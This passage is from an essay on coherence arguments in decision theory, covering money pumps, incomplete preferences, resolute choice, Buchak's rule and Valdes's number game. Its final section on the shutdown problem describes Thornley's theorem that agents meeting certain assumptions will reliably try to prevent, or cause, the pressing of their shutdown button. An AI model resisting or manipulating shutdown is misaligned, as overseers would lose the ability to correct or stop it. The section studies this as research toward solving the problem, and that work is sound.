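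Before the first offer, they sign a contract. John will no longer veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David will no longer veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They gain an anchovy pizza from John's promise one time in nine and lose one through David's promise just as often. So they still finish with anchovy 3 times in 9, but now with mushroom only once and pepperoni 5 times. John's and David's expected utilities each rise from 19/9 to 20/9.

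If the second offer is pepperoni half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the same contract lowers the chance of anchovy too much for David, because his promise would come into play twice as often as John's. As with the unequal odds for the two dealers, they can fix this by tossing a coin when they sign and holding David to his promise only if it lands heads. The contract then leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged again and moves some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni.

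Wentworth and Lorell show that preferences allow this kind of improvement if one option is preferred to another and a third can't be ranked against either. They call such preferences strongly incomplete, which means the same as having a preferential gap. They also show that without such a trio, options with no preference between them can be grouped as ties and the groups ranked, so some utility function fits. That function ranks the options but doesn't determine how the system weighs risks. They conclude that only preferences without gaps are stable, because a system with gaps always has a reason to sign another contract.

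A contract does not always help. Suppose John and David start with mushroom and get two offers, each equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. Without a contract they never finish with anchovy, so David has no anchovy to give up. They finish with mushroom only if both offers are anchovy, and no contract could get them pepperoni in that case. A commenter made a similar point about irreversible decisions. If one of two people has died, no later trade can bring him back, so a contract that relies on such a trade is useless.

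Wentworth and Lorell themselves mention several other weaknesses, including that their John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A pair that also thought ahead when trading might accept a mushroom pizza because nearby vegetarians would give them sausage for it. The mushroom pizza would then lose value as the time left to trade ran out, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

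Thornley's main reply was that the veto is only one way to decide with incomplete preferences, and a short-sighted one. If an agent holding mushroom knows that it can swap for anchovy and then swap that for pepperoni, it can make both swaps, and no contract can improve on this. If the agent is too short-sighted to see the second swap, it won't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He granted that a far-sighted designer could have a reason to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but the coherence argument was supposed to show that an advanced agent would complete its own preferences.

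He also doubted that the designer would always gain. Suppose that half the time, an agent that takes the album can later swap it for the egg and a dollar, and the other half, an agent that takes the egg can later swap it for the album and a dollar. A short-sighted agent misses a better result half the time whether it always takes the egg, always takes the album or picks at random, so a fixed ranking doesn't reduce how often it loses out.

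His reply works when the agent knows which swaps are coming, but it doesn't cover an agent that looks ahead without knowing which offer it will get. In the version with two offers, John and David may hold mushroom when the final offer turns out to be anchovy, or anchovy when it turns out to be pepperoni. No further swap follows in either case, so looking ahead at that point changes nothing. They gain only if they decided beforehand what to do in both cases.

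So Wentworth and Lorell are right that a committee can lose by its own preferences if it refuses every disputed trade, even when its members are far-sighted. But they haven't shown that it must complete its preferences to stop losing. It can choose a good plan for the offers it expects and leave its preferences incomplete for everything else.

### Unknown odds and changing weights

The case against "egg only if scratched" relies on the odds of each dealer coming, and an agent may not have any. "Egg only if perfect" is better for both members of the couple if the careless dealer's chance of coming is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range they need a randomised plan, and which one depends on the odds. Although some plan is better for both at any given odds, no single plan is better for both at all odds, so a couple with no idea which dealer is likelier can't find one that is sure to be an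 improvement.

They may also disagree. Suppose the husband is 90 per cent sure that the careless dealer will come, and the wife thinks the two are equally likely. By his reckoning, the careful dealer comes so rarely that he will give up the scratched egg for the album at most 2/9 as often as they take the perfect egg. By hers, they must do so at least half as often to make up for the albums she loses. No change of plan suits them both, so "egg only if scratched" is undominated by the couple's own beliefs and preferences, and still no utility function over the three things fits it. (The separating line still yields weights, but they favour the husband when the careless dealer comes and the wife when the careful one does.)

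This couple comes close to what Yudkowsky asked for. He could object that two people who can't agree on the odds are hardly a single agent, and that they would become more powerful by pooling what they know. Wentworth and Lorell point out that differing beliefs also make bets and insurance possible. This might save their argument, but they don't work out the details.

Even with agreed odds, an agent that uses different weights in different problems can lose overall, like the stallholder with two stalls. Suppose the couple always take the egg when the dealers call on Monday, and always take the album when they call again on Tuesday. If each person's points from the two days add up, the husband expects 1.5 points in total and the wife 2.5. If they instead took the egg only when it was perfect on each day, he would expect 2 and she would expect 3.

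If a couple agreed on the odds and planned every decision of their lives at once, they would need to use one set of weights throughout, and from then on they would look like an expected-utility maximiser. I think this is the best reason to expect very capable planners to do something close to maximising expected utility. This argument is weaker than the coherence argument, because it depends on how much the agent plans at once, and it doesn't fix the weights in advance.

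### A utility function drawn at random

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that gaps affect behaviour much, arguing that an agent with gaps lacks only a tie-breaking rule and that any such rule turns it back into an expected-utility maximiser. This is true of rules that amount to a fixed ranking. But "keep whatever you have" also breaks every tie, and it leads the veto committee to take the egg only if it is scratched.

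A related conjecture from the 2023 discussion is that such an agent acts as if it had drawn a utility function at random and then maximised it. In the example of the two dealers, only three strict rankings put the perfect egg above the scratched one. Ranking both eggs above the album leads to "always the egg", ranking both below it leads to "always the album", and ranking the album between them leads to "egg only if perfect". So the conjecture holds for an agent that picks one of these three undominated plans, but fails for one that takes the egg only if it is scratched, since none of the rankings produces that plan.

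It also describes an agent that tosses a coin at the door, whichever dealer comes. That agent behaves like one that drew "both eggs first" half the time and "album first" half the time. If the dealers are equally likely, it gets the album half the time, the perfect egg a quarter of the time and the scratched egg a quarter of the time. An agent that takes the egg only if it is perfect also gets the album half the time, but gets the perfect egg the other half. The coin-tosser therefore does worse by its own preferences, even though each of the two utility functions leads to an undominated plan.

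An undominated agent that knows the odds can choose by chance with at most one of the dealers. Choosing by chance between the scratched egg and the album is consistent only with a weight of exactly 2/3 on the husband, and doing so between the perfect egg and the album only with a weight of exactly 1/3. The sweetening test detects a gap by checking whether the agent still sometimes takes the album after the egg improves. It would miss the gap in an agent that planned for both dealers in advance and sometimes took the scratched egg from the careless one, because that agent would always take the perfect egg from the careful one.

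## Agents that break transitivity or independence

The traders and committees discussed so far all violate completeness, but an agent can also fail to be an expected-utility maximiser by violating transitivity or independence. Some such agents can rank every pair of options, so the comparison to a rock doesn't apply to them.

### Cycles and other failures of transitivity

Yudkowsky's money pump argument for transitivity works like the traveller's taxi rides. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A and pays a penny to trade it for C, another to trade C for B, and a third to get A back.

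This works only if the agent treats each choice as its last, an objection made in the post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works out what happens if the agent looks ahead. Suppose it knows that three offers are coming and that only the last costs a penny. It would accept the last offer, so trading C for B would leave it with A less a penny. It prefers C to that, so it swaps A for C and then stops, having lost nothing.

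In Gustafsson's answer, the dealer asks for the money first. He offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C in exchange for A. The agent would accept this last offer because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would accept B at the second offer because it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay therefore means ending with B, and the agent prefers A minus a penny to B. So the agent pays the penny to keep A, though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

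A cycle also leaves an agent without a best option to aim for. Thoma describes a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which someone wears a device that causes pain and can turn it up one notch a week, receiving $10,000 each time. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so she always prefers the next one. But after a thousand notches she would give up all the money to be back at zero, so wherever she stops, she prefers another setting.

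An agent can violate transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher utility than C, and the agent doesn't prefer A to C. But the agent doesn't prefer C to A either, so its preferences don't form a cycle, and it prefers neither of the other options to A.

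The commenter DaemonicSigil thought a dealer could money-pump this agent too. The agent starts with A and may swap it for C, having no preference between them. It then pays a penny for B and another for A, and ends up with A, two pennies poorer. Thornley replied that an agent capable of backward induction would foresee that taking C leads to A less two pennies, and so would keep A.

The agent can't rely on the trader's policy of never taking anything worse than what it has turned down. Suppose it turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B, because the agent prefers A to B, but allows C, so the agent would have to take C although it prefers B. Thornley's proof that the policy never backfires rules out such cases by assuming that strict preferences are transitive.

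In a follow-up case, foresight has the odd effect of making the agent pay a penny to avoid a branch that only offers it more options. Suppose it can have A for a penny or C for free. If no more offers follow, it may take either. Now suppose that after taking C, it could pay a penny for B and then another penny for A. It could refuse both offers, but it knows it would accept them and end up with A for two pennies, so it always buys A for one penny at the start.

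Thornley called this behaviour irrational but not dominated. The agent ends with A less a penny, when it could have had C, B less a penny, or A less two pennies. It prefers its own result to the last two and can't rank it against C, so it has not passed up anything better. The behaviour seems irrational because the agent avoids C on account of offers it could refuse. An expected-utility maximiser would never avoid C for that reason.

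The difference matters because an agent that has followed a dominated strategy has a reason to change, namely that it would rather have done something else, and this agent has no such reason. Someone could add the premise that advanced agents never object to having extra options, but that premise would need its own defence.

The agent is easier to exploit if it is indifferent between A and C instead of having a gap. Its preferences are then complete, and Gustafsson gives a money pump against them. The agent holds A, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one: A less a penny, then B, then C with a small bonus, then plain C. If the agent reached the last offer, it might accept, since it is indifferent between A and C. It would therefore accept the third offer, because C with the bonus is better than plain C and, on Gustafsson's assumptions, no worse than A. At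 the second offer it would take B, which it prefers to C even with the bonus. It therefore pays the penny at the first offer.

Petersen's results support the same distinction. No series of trades can force a loss on a Suzumura-consistent agent. The agent with the gap is Suzumura consistent, but the indifferent agent isn't, because it likes C at least as much as A, A more than B, and B more than C. An agent with complete preferences therefore gains little by breaking transitivity.

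### The Allais choices

Independence is more promising. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries, which we can represent with a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
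| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between one million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of five million in the second.

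No utility function fits both answers. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning a million has a utility of 1, and winning five million has a utility of *v*. Choosing the safe option in the first question requires 1 to be greater than 0.10*v* + 0.89, so *v* must be less than 1.1. Choosing the risky option in the second requires 0.10*v* to be greater than 0.11, so *v* must be more than 1.1.

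The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. Under independence, they should not affect which option one prefers. The post *On The Independence Axiom* credits this axiom with "enormous structural work" in the theorem and calls the other three relatively uncontroversial, though completeness is more controversial than that suggests.

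One could try to save expected utility by describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is bitter, so perhaps it should count as a different outcome from ordinary nothing. Thoma discusses a similar case, named after the economist Mark Machina. Ninety-nine tickets out of a hundred win a trip to Venice, and the agent chooses whether the last wins a film about Venice or a dull evening at home. Someone who normally prefers the film may still choose the dull evening here, because the film would remind her of the trip she had missed. Thoma thinks we can fairly treat the film with disappointment as a separate outcome, but that the Allais choices are harder to explain away. To test the coherence argument, we can stipulate that the agent cares only about the money.

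### Changing its mind halfway

Suppose someone draws the agent's ticket and announces only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it is, the agent chooses between a guaranteed million and a gamble that pays five million on ten of the eleven tickets and nothing on the other. If it isn't, the agent gets a million in the first game and nothing in the second.

Before the draw, an agent with Allais preferences plans to take the million in the first game and the gamble in the second. But once it hears that its ticket is among the first eleven, it faces the same choice in both games. If it considers only the outcomes that are still possible, it must choose the same way in both and so abandon its plan in one of them.

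Suppose that after the announcement the agent would prefer to gamble. In the first game, it then ends up with the risky lottery, although it preferred a certain million. If it foresees this, it will pay a lawyer $100 in advance to hold it to the million. Paying the lawyer is a dominated strategy, because the agent could get the million without the fee by keeping to its plan. If the agent would instead prefer the million after the announcement, the same problem arises in the second game, where it pays someone to make it gamble.

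Gustafsson turns this into a pump that works whichever option the agent would prefer after the announcement. Before any ticket is drawn, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the risky lottery from the first choice or the safe one from the second. Either way, it gets the lottery it likes less in that pair, and after the toss it will pay $2 to swap it for the other. Viewed from before the toss, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of five million, a 50 per cent chance of one million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, whether or not it will swap. Swapping would just leave it $2 poorer, so if the dealer offers to go away for $1 before the toss, the agent pays, although it could have refused every trade and kept its money.

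This pump needs the agent to look ahead and to ignore closed branches. It doesn't need complete preferences, though Gustafsson's argument for the full independence axiom does. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that defending different versions of the axiom requires significantly different assumptions.

### Keeping the plan

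The philosopher Edward McClennen answered that the agent should make a plan and carry it out, which he called resolute choice. In the first game, a resolute agent takes the million because that was its plan, and it doesn't pay a lawyer. In the game with the coin, it refuses both the swap and the offer to go away. Machina defended a similar view on different grounds. He argued that an agent that breaks independence shouldn't evaluate the rest of a decision tree as if it had started there, because the risks it has already run still affect how it values what is left.

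Gustafsson objects that it is hard to say what the resolute agent is doing when it takes the million. It may still prefer the gamble and be acting against its own preference, which he considers irrational. The plan may have been a good means to its ends when the agent made it, but the agent now has an option it likes better.

Adopting the plan might instead change the agent's preferences, so that it now wants the million. Gustafsson replies that the agent then avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences it was meant to defend. He adds that changing preferences is a further option that belongs in the decision tree, and that it could have drawbacks that make it unattractive. He makes the same point about an agent whose plan leaves it unable to do anything else, and notes that people can clearly still depart from their plans.

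Or the agent might care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson objects that whatever reasons it had for the plan no longer apply, and that valuing the plan for its own sake is another way of honouring a sunk cost.

The trader with the egg and the album faces a milder version of this criticism. Gustafsson told Thornley that the trader's policy was a form of resolute choice he had already considered, the "Conservative Approach", in which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson rejects this approach too, because he thinks closed branches shouldn't matter. But the trader never takes something it likes less than what is on offer, while the agent in the first game may have to, if it would prefer the gamble when it considers only the remaining options.

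A defender can question whether the agent "prefers the gamble" after the announcement, since that phrase describes what it would choose if the game had started there. If its preferences are about whole lotteries, it may never have had a separate preference about the remainder, and in the whole lottery it prefers the plan that takes the million. Gustafsson would call this irrational, since the other 89 tickets can no longer win. That may be right about how a rational person should think, but it is the agent that ignores the other tickets that ends up paying the lawyer.

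His objections about what an agent must give up to bind itself, and whether it can bind itself at all, are also weaker when the agent is a machine. A program that works out all its moves at the start and then executes them doesn't have to give up anything to bind itself, because it never reconsiders. And how planning feels to people is little evidence about whether such a program could depart from its plan.

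So the agent can avoid the loss either by coming to satisfy independence or by learning to keep its plans. As with the trader's gap, the wish to avoid losses gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Buchak's rule

A resolute agent still needs a way to choose its plan. Economists first developed independence-breaking rules to describe how people actually choose, but the philosopher Lara Buchak defends one such rule as rational.

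Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome. Then, for each step up to the next better outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. The function *r* rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does, and describes the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent gives uncertain gains less weight than expected utility does, and values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it.

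An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a million and 2 for five million makes the Allais choices. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 1. The risky one gives a 0.99 chance of at least a million and a 0.10 chance of five million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

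The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, because the rule assigns every lottery a number. It also never prefers a lottery that offers worse chances throughout. If it heard the announcement in the first game and considered only what was left, it would value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and give up the million. If it is resolute, it takes the million instead and loses nothing.

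But the timing of the plan matters. Suppose the agent has to plan before a fair coin flip determines which of the two Allais choices it will face.

| Plan | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 55.5% | 0% | 0.3080 |
| Risky in both | 54.5% | 10% | 0.3070 |
| Safe first, risky second | 55% | 5% | 0.3050 |
| Risky first, safe second | 55% | 5% | 0.3050 |

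The third plan is the Allais pattern, and it ties for last. The agent picks the safe option in both choices, which also maximizes expected utility for any *v* below 1.1. If the chance of facing the first choice drops below about 44 per cent, the agent picks the risky option in both, which maximizes expected utility for any *v* above 1.1. With these numbers, the agent never plans to make the Allais choices as long as it might face either one.

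So an observer who sees only one complete plan can describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, but will infer different utilities depending on the odds. An agent told from the start that it faces the first choice takes the safe option, and an identical agent told that it faces the second takes the risky one. Neither follows a dominated strategy, but no single utility function fits both choices.

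Critics of resolute choice can also ask from what moment the agent is supposed to be resolute. An agent that starts planning before the coin toss will act differently from one that starts after it, and Buchak's rule alone doesn't specify which starting point to use.

Planning many decisions together brings the agent closer to maximising expected utility in another way. Suppose a fair coin toss wins it 2 units of utility or loses it 1. An expected-utility maximiser values this bet at 0.5 and accepts. Buchak's agent values it at −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25 and refuses. But suppose the units add up across bets and the agent considers a hundred such bets as a package. The total averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15. Buchak's agent values the package at about 41.5, the average of the worse of two draws, so it accepts. If it refused the bets one at a time, it would pass up something it values highly,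 as the stallholder did when she tossed a separate coin at each stall. With ten thousand bets, it values the package at about 0.49 per bet, close to the expected-utility maximiser's 0.5.

### An agent with no prior

Buchak's agent has ordinary probabilities and only weighs them unusually. Yudkowsky asked for something that nobody can view as Bayesian, and an example from Daniel Ellsberg fits that part of his request better. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference suggests that black is less likely than red, and the second suggests that it is more likely, so no prior fits both.

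These preferences follow from a simple rule that ranks each bet by its lowest expected payoff over all the ways the urn might be filled. Red is then worth about $33 and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth about $67 and "red or yellow" about $33. This ranking is also complete. An agent that follows it can lose money to Gustafsson's coin pump, but keeping to a plan again prevents the loss.

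Planning ahead makes this agent look Bayesian too. If a fair coin decides which of the two choices it will face, the plan "red in the first, black or yellow in the second" wins half the time whatever colour the ball is. No other plan guarantees a better chance, so the agent can choose it. A Bayesian who thought the three colours equally likely could also choose it, since she would value all four plans at $50.

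### Whether these agents meet the challenge better

Some of the complaints about the trader don't apply to Buchak's agent, because its preferences are complete. Nobody can say that it avoids losses by not caring, since every swap it isn't indifferent to leaves it better or worse off. Its preferences also determine what it will do except when options tie, whereas the preferences of the couple with the two dealers left three plans open. And Wentworth and Lorell's contract can't improve on the agent's preferences, because the contract only works where there is a preferential gap.

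Buchak's agent needs more self-control than the trader to do this, because it has to take the million even though it would gamble if it were choosing afresh. Anyone who thinks capable agents will always reconsider therefore has a stronger case against Buchak's agent than against the trader.

If the inputs in Yudkowsky's challenge are the two Allais choices and the agent knows the odds in advance, Buchak's agent does what some expected-utility maximiser would do. We can see that it departs from expected utility only by comparing what it does under different odds or from different starting points. Those comparisons refute the claim that an undominated agent with complete and transitive preferences must have one utility function that fits all its choices. But Yudkowsky could still describe each of the agent's plans, taken alone, as Bayesian.

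## A player who refuses to bet on an unknown number

*Let's look for coherence theorems* (Valdes, 2023) describes a game in which one plan fits no pair of prior and utility function, although no other plan dominates it. Every plan that Buchak's agent makes fits some such pair. Valdes, a LessWrong user, was responding to the argument over Thornley's post. Some readers had called the missing theorem a trivial corollary of the complete class theorem. Valdes wasn't sure exactly what they were claiming, and so turned the claim into a conjecture precise enough to refute.

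### The conjecture

The conjecture is about games with one player, who knows the rules. A hidden state contains everything the player doesn't know, including how any future dice will land. On each turn the player learns something about this state and picks an action, and the game may never end. The hidden state and the actions determine an outcome. The player's preferences between outcomes are transitive, but some outcomes may not be comparable, and none is assigned a numerical value.

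In Valdes's example, someone rolls a twenty-sided die and tells the player only the last digit. The player can pass, or bet one point that a second roll will be higher. The hidden state is the pair of rolls, and a strategy is a choice to pass or bet for each digit the player might hear.

Domination is judged state by state, as it was for the stallholder. A strategy maximises expected utility if it is the best available strategy under some prior and some utility function that respects the player's preferences. Valdes conjectured that every strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility in this sense is dominated. A counterexample would have to be an undominated strategy that isn't the best available under any such prior and utility function.

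### The game

The hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play or name a whole number, and loses only by naming the hidden one. (In Valdes's version, the player names a number by choosing "increment" that many times and then "stop".) The player prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing, but the game doesn't specify by how much, so winning might mean getting a cookie and losing might mean death.

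No strategy dominates refusing, because every other strategy involves naming a number, and if that number is the hidden one, the player would have done better to refuse.

But refusing is never best. Suppose winning is worth 1, refusing 0 and losing −9. If the player thinks a number has probability *p* of being the hidden one, naming it is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/10. At most ten numbers can have a probability of 1/10 or more, so among any eleven numbers at least one is worth naming. Different utilities only change the threshold. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player needs a number with a probability below one in 1,000,001, and every prior over infinitely many numbers includes one. Refusing is undominated but best for no prior, so the conjecture is false.

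Expected-utility maximisers have trouble with this game too. If a player's prior gives every number some chance, no strategy is best, because some other number is always less likely than the one the player names. Naming 7 is best only for a player who is certain that the hidden number isn't 7. But under any prior, a player can get as close to a certain win as it likes by naming an unlikely enough number, so refusing still gives up almost a full point.

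### Rolling dice

Valdes's strategies pick one definite action in each situation. Suppose instead that the player can also randomise, and that the values of winning, refusing and losing are fixed at 1, 0 and −9. The player can then name a number from 1 to 11 at random, each with equal probability. If the hidden number is in this range, the player wins with probability 10/11 and loses with probability 1/11, for an expected value of 10/11 − 9/11 = 1/11. If the hidden number is above 11, the player always wins. Both results are better than 0, so this random strategy dominates refusing.

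Eleven numbers are enough only because losing is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were twenty times as bad, the player would need at least 22 numbers. No single way of randomising works for every ratio, because some number must be the most likely to be named. If the player names that number with a chance of 1 in 11, and losing is at least ten times as bad as winning is good, the strategy is no better than refusing when that number is the hidden one. A player that only ranks the outcomes therefore can't find a mixture that is sure to be an improvement, although an onlooker who has settled on particular utilities always can.

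This difference disappears if there are finitely many numbers. Suppose the hidden number is between 1 and 10, and the player can name only those. If all ten are equally likely, naming any of them is worth 0, so refusing ties for best. With eleven numbers and the same utilities, refusing is never best, and choosing a number by dice dominates it. The complete class theorem leads one to expect this match between being dominated and never being best, and Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove it for any finite set of options in *Dominance and Optimality*.

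If the outcomes are only ranked, the onlooker can justify refusing in the game with eleven numbers by setting the value of losing at −10, which makes the player more risk-averse. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) shows that in finite problems, making someone more risk-averse in each state never causes an undominated option to become dominated by a mixture. Domination by single options depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change. *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* (Gafarov and Salcedo, 2014) reports a related result for games. For any ranking, there are utilities that make the two kinds of domination agree when players repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies. In Valdes's game, however, the list of numbers never ends, so no loss is bad enough to make refusing best.

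### A strategy that survives the dice

If the player can randomize, refusing to bet is a mistake once the utilities are known, but the conjecture still fails. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then names the number of tosses. The player names 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on.

No mixture dominates the coin-tosser's strategy. Another player that never refuses can do better against one hidden number only by naming that number less often. It must then name some other number more often, and it does worse when that one is hidden. Refusing some of the time doesn't help either, because the coin-tosser is almost certain to win when the hidden number is very large, and a player that refuses even one time in a thousand can't match that.

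Yet no prior makes the strategy best. Every prior gives some number a higher probability than another, and the coin-tosser would gain by naming the more probable number less often and the less probable one more often. This holds for any ratio of loss to gain. So even when utilities are known and the player can randomise freely, a strategy can be undominated without maximising expected utility for any prior.

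The coin-tosser is a less impressive counterexample than the player who refuses, though. If the hidden number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, the coin-tosser names it about one time in a thousand, so its expected value is about 0.99, when the best possible is 1. With a prior spread over a million numbers, the shortfall is about 0.00001. Spreading the prior over more numbers can therefore make the coin-tosser look as close to an expected-utility maximiser as one likes, whereas refusing falls almost a full point short under every prior.

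### A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The probabilities must add up to 1, but the total would be infinite if each number had the same positive probability, and zero if each had probability zero. This argument assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of separate events can be added up even when the list of events is infinite. Some decision theorists require only finite additivity, which applies the rule only to finite lists. This allows a fair lottery in which every number has probability zero.

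*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) proved a very general result four years before Valdes asked whether anyone knew of a relevant one. If both the prior and the player's way of randomising need only be finitely additive, every undominated rule is best for some prior, however many options and states there are. The proof requires numerical utilities, with a limit on how good an outcome can be.

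In Valdes's game, a player using a fair lottery has probability zero of naming the hidden number, so its expected value is 1 in every state. This beats refusing at any ratio of loss to gain, and beats the coin-tosser, which always has some chance of losing. Schervish and colleagues also prove that if a rule's possible losses are limited and no prior makes it best, some other rule beats it by at least a fixed margin in every state. Here, the fair lottery beats refusing by 1. But coins and dice can't produce such a lottery, so an actual player couldn't use it to improve on refusing.

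Finite additivity also undermines the other half of the match between undominated and best. Suppose the player is offered a free ticket worth 1/*n* points if the hidden number is *n*. The ticket is worth something in every state, so turning it down is a dominated choice. But if the player's prior gives each number probability zero, then the hidden number has probability zero of being below 1,000, and the ticket is worth at most a thousandth of a point with probability one. The same reasoning works for a millionth of a point or any other positive amount, so the ticket's expected utility is zero. The player can therefore turn it down and still maximise expected utility.

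*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a later LessWrong post, uses this kind of construction to show that Savage's axioms lead to such ties when there are countably many states. This happens because Savage gives a probability to every set of states. A commenter pointed out that the construction depends on finite additivity. The author agreed that the problem disappears if one requires countable additivity and allows fewer sets to count as events, but Valdes's counterexamples then apply again.

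### Shorter games

Valdes also considered easier versions of the conjecture and thought the complete class theorem would prove it for games in which only the first move matters. The game must also have finitely many options, because a player can name a number in a single move.

Even then, the player has to be able to rank all the outcomes. Suppose a coin is about to land heads or tails, and an agent that can't compare the egg with the album has three options:

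| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | egg | album |
| Second | egg and a dollar | egg |
| Third | album | album and a dollar |

Neither the second option nor the third dominates the first, because each gives the agent something it can't compare with what the first would give. But no prior and utility function make the first option best. If the egg is worth more than the album, the second option is better whatever the odds. If the album is worth more, the third is better. If they are worth the same, the other two options are never worse than the first, and at least one is better.

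Valdes left open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length, and suggested that such games might reduce to one-move games. They do if the player has finitely many possible actions and observations on each turn. The player then has only finitely many complete plans, and choosing one at the start counts as a single move. The conjecture therefore holds for these games if the player can rank every outcome. Without a maximum length, even a player with two actions per turn can name any number, as in Valdes's original game.

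### Money left on the table

One commenter thought that Valdes's definition of domination was too strict, since it counts refusing as undominated whenever the player might lose the bet, however good the odds and the prize. The commenter argued that a player who considers only the worst case will turn down free money unless it is certain that taking it is safe. Valdes replied that the complete class theorem uses the same standard of domination, and that one can't appeal to good odds because the conjecture was supposed to settle whether the player must have odds at all.

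Valdes is right about the logic, but refusing does look foolish for the reason given in the complaint. Once the utilities are fixed at 1 for winning and −9 for losing, and the player can randomize, even a player that judges every strategy by its lowest expected payoff will play, because naming one of eleven numbers at random guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1/11. Only a player that won't say how much worse losing is than winning can refuse without making a mistake. A player may have good reason not to say if she could win a cookie or lose her life.

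### Richer environments

Another commenter guessed that such counterexamples would stop working in richer environments. In a simple game, a strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility may happen to avoid every loss, but if anything could happen, a maximiser would find a way to get more, or an adversary would find a way to exploit the strategy. As environments became more complex, the undominated strategies would concentrate around utility maximisation.

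Valdes found this hard to state as a theorem. Adding rules that make no difference makes any game more complex, but the counterexample still works. If there are infinitely many undominated strategies, it is also unclear what it means for *most* of them to maximise utility, unless one first chooses a way to measure the set.

The commenter then added that a person's preferences must also be simple compared with the world. Otherwise, even richer environments won't show that she follows a dominated strategy, because she can always declare another pair of outcomes incomparable. Suppose a woman turns down her first suitor and all the later ones seem worse, so she follows Thornley's policy for the trader and refuses them too. If she can't compare staying single with any of the marriages, she hasn't followed a dominated strategy. Valdes answered that the number game already meets this condition,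 since its rules can be as complicated as one likes while the player still has only three outcomes to rank. The two also never agreed on how to measure complexity. Valdes meant the length of the shortest program that runs the game, but the commenter meant something like the complexity of the real world, where the basic laws may be short while good strategies are long.

The commenter's guess is correct for the number game if "richer" means that the player also faces other choices. Suppose it must also accept or refuse bets with known odds, and its choices show that it treats losing as nine times as bad as winning is good. Refusing to name a number is then dominated. Refusing some of the time is also dominated, because the player could instead name one of eleven numbers at random on those occasions. Every undominated strategy names a number every time and comes as close as one likes to being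 best for some prior.

This argument assumes that the player's other choices fit a single ratio of loss to gain, but the choices of an agent with preferential gaps, or one like Buchak's, need not do so. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* gives a more general result. Its premises are about behaviour at every choice point, and they hold exactly when an agent maximises expected utility. But the paper doesn't derive those premises from the avoidance of dominated strategies, so its result isn't the theorem Valdes was looking for.

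## Agents trained to have no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley wants agents to have incomplete preferences in order to solve the shutdown problem, and he and his colleagues have trained small AI systems to have such preferences. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that pursues its goals competently, shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press.

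Two theorems suggest that this is difficult. Nate Soares and colleagues proved the first in 2015, and Thornley proved the second in 2024. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a central result from Thornley's paper. An agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
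- Its preferences are transitive.
- It likes a better chance of a lottery it prefers.
- It doesn't mind probability moving between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- It reasons by backward induction.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

Such an agent reliably keeps the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

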